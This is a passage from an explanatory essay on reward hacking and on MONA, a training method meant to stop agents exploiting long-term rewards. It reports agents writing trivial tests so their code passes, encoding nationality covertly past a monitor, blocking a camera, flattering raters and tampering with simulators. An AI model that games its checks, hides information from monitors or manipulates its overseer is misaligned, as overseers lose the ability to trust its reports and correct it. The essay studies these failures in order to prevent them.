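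With V = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. If its chance is 0.5, the proxy needs fewer than five bits. The requirement therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues expect a realistic requirement to be far too large to meet. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes because most would be impossible.

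The independence assumption is hard to accept as it stands, because it means that learning a blackout in one city is bad provides no information about whether a blackout in the next city is bad. Marklund and colleagues prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays large if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But they still assume the groups are independent of one another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

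They also prove that limiting the agent can help. In this version, the agent maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the best uninformed policies),

where a small λ keeps it close to harmless behaviour. However little information the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, as long as some of the uninformed policies can turn out better than others. In practice, developers can stop training early or penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. The theorem doesn't show them how to find the right limit, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

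### Do the conditions hold here?

None of the agents above meets all these conditions. The vending agents had a fixed goal that depended only on an outcome, but they didn't know their environment fully, and they were guided by more than the goal in their instructions. GPT-6 Astra didn't lie, although nothing about maximizing its balance ruled out lying, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Earlier training had presumably shaped which actions they would take. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, which they call "deontological".

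The boat in CoastRunners comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since it pursued a fixed score very effectively. But it lived in a small world where it could reliably reach the outcomes that mattered, so p was probably high and the designers needed to supply little more information to fix the reward. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's training after seeing the results, and Silver and Sutton's reward adapts, so neither case meets the condition that the proxy stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback of this kind as a possible remedy, while Byrnes doubts that it would restrain a capable agent, and the theorem doesn't settle which view is right.

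The mild harm in these cases is compatible with the theorem but is not evidence for it. The theorem applies to any fixed reward for outcomes, and one of its authors' examples is a count of unit tests passed, so it gives no reason to prefer broad outcomes to narrow events.

### Real results by unacceptable means

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. The agent edits the simulator so that the tests pass. It also loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. This reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

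The edited simulator resembles most of the failures with narrow events, in which agents produced the measured event without doing the task. A tamper-proof simulator would prevent that kind of editing. The loosened thresholds are different, because the count of outages is accurate. Claude Opus 5's profits were also real within the simulation, so a more careful audit of its bank account would have found nothing wrong. Securing the measurement doesn't help when an agent achieves a broad outcome by unacceptable means.

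Broad outcomes can also fail as measures if the agent can influence the people who provide the measurement. An agent might mildly distort a rating by flattering the user or, in a severe case, bribe a Spanish examiner. A designer can reduce the agent's control, for example by getting the rating from someone who didn't talk to the agent, or by waiting until the user knows how the advice turned out.

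To keep an agent from reaching its goal by bad means, the designer has to widen the criterion to include the people it harms, or restrict what the agent may do. In its test with real money, Andon Labs set rules that banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Such rules protect customers even when mistreating them would be profitable, but each rule is itself a narrow check. An agent could offer a refund button that few customers manage to find, so somebody still has to look at how it follows the rules.

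## Rewarding an action for its expected results

A designer can have an overseer judge each action in advance by how good its consequences are likely to be, and reward the agent for that judgement instead of for the profit it makes. The overseer can consider as broad a range of consequences as it likes, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens later. A lie that saves money next month therefore earns the agent no reward unless the overseer approves of the lie itself.

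### The case for supervising the process

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argued for this kind of supervision in 2022. It contrasted training a system on its final results with giving feedback on individual steps that people can follow. A business adviser trained on results would learn from the returns on past decisions, while one trained on process would learn which decisions a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged to be good before seeing the results.

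Ought's first reason is that many important tasks produce results too late to learn from. If a policy takes 30 years to have its effect, nobody can wait that long to reward good advice about it, but people can check now whether the advice rests on sound evidence. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched earlier copies succeed.

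The second reason is that Ought expects capable systems to exploit flaws in measures of results, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If no reward depends on the measured result, tampering with it doesn't increase the system's reward.

But an overseer's opinion of a step is also a measure, and an agent can try to game it, as policies did when they got high scores from process reward models with empty solutions. Judging single steps still has an advantage, because the agent has only one step in which to do so instead of a whole project. Ought also concedes that training end to end on a single metric almost always improves that metric, and that systems trained this way displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Developers will therefore be under pressure to go back to rewarding results.

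### How MONA removes the later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

Under MONA, it maximises only

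r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimisation is short-sighted, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The program will pass 70% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. The overseer slightly prefers thorough tests. The two possible first actions compare as follows, using invented scores and no discounting.

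| First move | Approval | Later reward for the code | Ordinary total | MONA reward for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent tries both moves equally often, the trivial tests score 0.1 above average under ordinary training, which reinforces them. Under MONA they score 0.05 below average and are discouraged. The agent still earns 1.0 for the code whenever it has written trivial tests, but that reward reinforces only the code, not the tests that made it easy to earn.

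Under ordinary training, the overseer could also deter the trivial tests by preferring the thorough ones by more than 0.3, but choosing that margin requires knowing how much reward the trick will earn later. Under MONA, any preference for the thorough tests is enough, even if the overseer has never thought of the trick.

Scoring each step doesn't have this effect by itself, because ordinary training usually credits each step with later rewards too. Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same step scores in their main experiments, so the two differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

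### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment closely resembled the example. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to solve it. A frozen copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

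After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used an already sorted list, and the function returned its input unchanged. A small penalty for long code probably encouraged this, since calling Python's sorting function would have added eight characters and a penalty of 0.016 points. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

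The overseer's scores did not directly reward the MONA agent for writing thorough tests, and simple tests are easier to get right. Its tests probably stayed varied because the original model already tended to write varied tests and training did not discourage it. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have continued to do so.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

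The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, its score fell sharply, so it must have been passing that information along in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

The monitor didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still passed the information on covertly. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising particular thoughts in a model's visible reasoning changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Wang and colleagues list MONA among the remedies for reward hacking, alongside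 a proposal to limit how strongly training optimises written reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative.

The third experiment allowed longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route took 8 moves and the trick took 20, the agent would earn 0.92 points for the intended route and 1.80 for the trick.

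Here the researchers calculated approval from the later rewards of a policy that did the task properly. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As they lengthened its horizon, so that it took more future rewards into account, it began to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the agent less reliable, and it then needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all. At some noise levels, an agent with a medium horizon still performed well without blocking the camera.

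One agent also started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing this after training with MONA. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, as well as which tricks an agent discovers. But the approval already contained the right answer, so the grid experiment shows what MONA can do with good approval, not how to get that approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also had pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always find a profitable long-term scheme, though the researchers suspect problems with their training setup.

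### Byrnes's objection

In 2023, Byrnes examined an earlier version of the idea and agreed that it solves a real problem. If training never rewards an action for its later consequences in the world, an agent that gains money, influence or computing power isn't rewarded when these later prove useful. But he doubted that an agent trained this way could get much done.

His main argument is that an overseer needs context to judge a proposed action. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but the overseer can't know that without understanding the design, the metal and what the agent has learned so far. Recognising the proposal as reasonable isn't enough, because the agent isn't trying to finish the aircraft. The overseer therefore has to prefer the useful proposal to all the others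 that only look useful.

This is demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that only one of 1,000 proposals would advance the project, and that the overseer gives the top score to that proposal and to 1% of the others. About ten useless proposals then tie with the useful one, so an agent that cares only about approval has about a 1 in 11 chance of picking it. Byrnes thought that the overseer might have to redo much of the project to give reliable approval.

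The overseer will also reject good moves that it can't understand. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

In the comments on the blog post *MONA* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of MONA's developers confirmed that MONA is the same idea Byrnes had described. The comments also contain most of a reply to the objection. The overseer sees the history of the task, and its mistakes need not make the task fail. If it wrongly approves of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table, it can approve of going back as the next step. The agent wastes some time but still makes the booking.

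For harder tasks, AI debaters could argue over which of two next steps is better, with a person as the judge. The person would also mark down steps that they couldn't follow, even correct ones. The debate helps when the history is too long for the person to read, because a debater can point out the parts that matter.

The reply is strongest on what to compare MONA with. People are probably easier to fool about the result of several weeks' work than about one step of it. If nobody can judge the finished aircraft design reliably, an agent trained on the result may learn to produce a design that only looks good. That agent could score higher than the MONA agent and still be less useful, as happened with the trivial tests.

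This seems right for tasks whose results are hard to judge, but it doesn't help when results are easy to check. A win at Go is exactly what the designers of a Go program want, so they would give up moves like AlphaGo's for no benefit. The same is true of a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem.

Farquhar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect MONA agents to be competent. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert would earn after it. If the expert would earn 5 points after action A and 7 after action B, but usually picks A, a MONA agent picks B. They prove that such an agent always earns at least as much of the stated reward as the expert. However, the proof assumes that the approval is exactly right, and Byrnes doubts that an overseer can achieve this.

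The MONA paper also proves that if approval equals the most reward that can be collected after each action, MONA finds the policy that is best by the stated reward. On the grid, blocking the camera collects the most reward, so approval set this way would favour it. MONA is safe only to the extent that the overseer's judgement is better than the stated reward.

Nobody has measured how much MONA would reduce performance on a long, realistic task. In early 2025 its developers advised against using it on the systems of the time, partly because they saw little serious reward hacking. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have spent several days working together to deceive an automatic scorer.

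Byrnes still rejects MONA in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), mainly because he expects it to make agents less capable. But he thinks current chatbots benefit from something like it, because developers train them partly on ratings of single responses, which gives the chatbots little reason to plan for the long term. He warns that developers may give up this protection to make their models more capable.

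### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that an agent can complete in a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still special-case its own tests, and sometimes did, but the penalty for long code meant that this did not increase its reward. Flattery is another single-step exploit, since one pleasant answer can earn an immediate thumbs-up.

MONA's protection therefore depends on the size of a step. If one step covers a week of work, the agent can write the trivial tests and collect the reward for passing them in the same step, and MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Each step should also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage, which could severely limit step size for a very capable agent.

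The agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer. Using a diagram of which events affect which rewards, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control its current approval. Letting the agent explain its actions helps an overseer who lacks context, but also gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer. Byrnes expects such explanations to drift towards manipulation and even false claims. He considers this much less dangerous than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape.

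An agent might pursue a long-term scheme even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Each step of a harmful plan could happen to look good to the overseer. The agent could also have developed its own aims and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. Byrnes thinks this is likely in very capable agents, because an agent has to think about the future to predict what an overseer will approve of, and may come to care about the future itself. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah find the concern reasonable but don't think it is bound to happen.

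### When approval depends on results

An overseer might try to improve its judgement of an action by finding out what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help with a plan the overseer could carry out | The agent can't use plans beyond the overseer's ability |
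| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The overseer rejects good moves it doesn't understand |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may see that an exploit will score well and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task itself in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any exploit that works in the simulation earns approval |
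| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tested one of the less safe methods on the loan applications. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the result as approval instead of judging the summary itself. The agent was still short-sighted, but it soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. This result also rules out step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from checking how often a partial solution leads to the right answer.

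A little feedback from the world may be acceptable. One of the developers suggested in the comments that the overseer of an agent using a computer should see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page a click opens. That would catch simple mistakes without rewarding the agent for later results.

In practice, the approval would probably come from a trained model, because people can't judge every step. Heath (2026) tried this on the grid with the camera in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked DeepMind's published data from a version of the experiment that used a neural network, and confirmed the original analysis without new training runs. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and approval based on the correct policy, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9%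 of attempts.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Most of the results come from single runs, and the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn which classifier mistakes let it block the camera.
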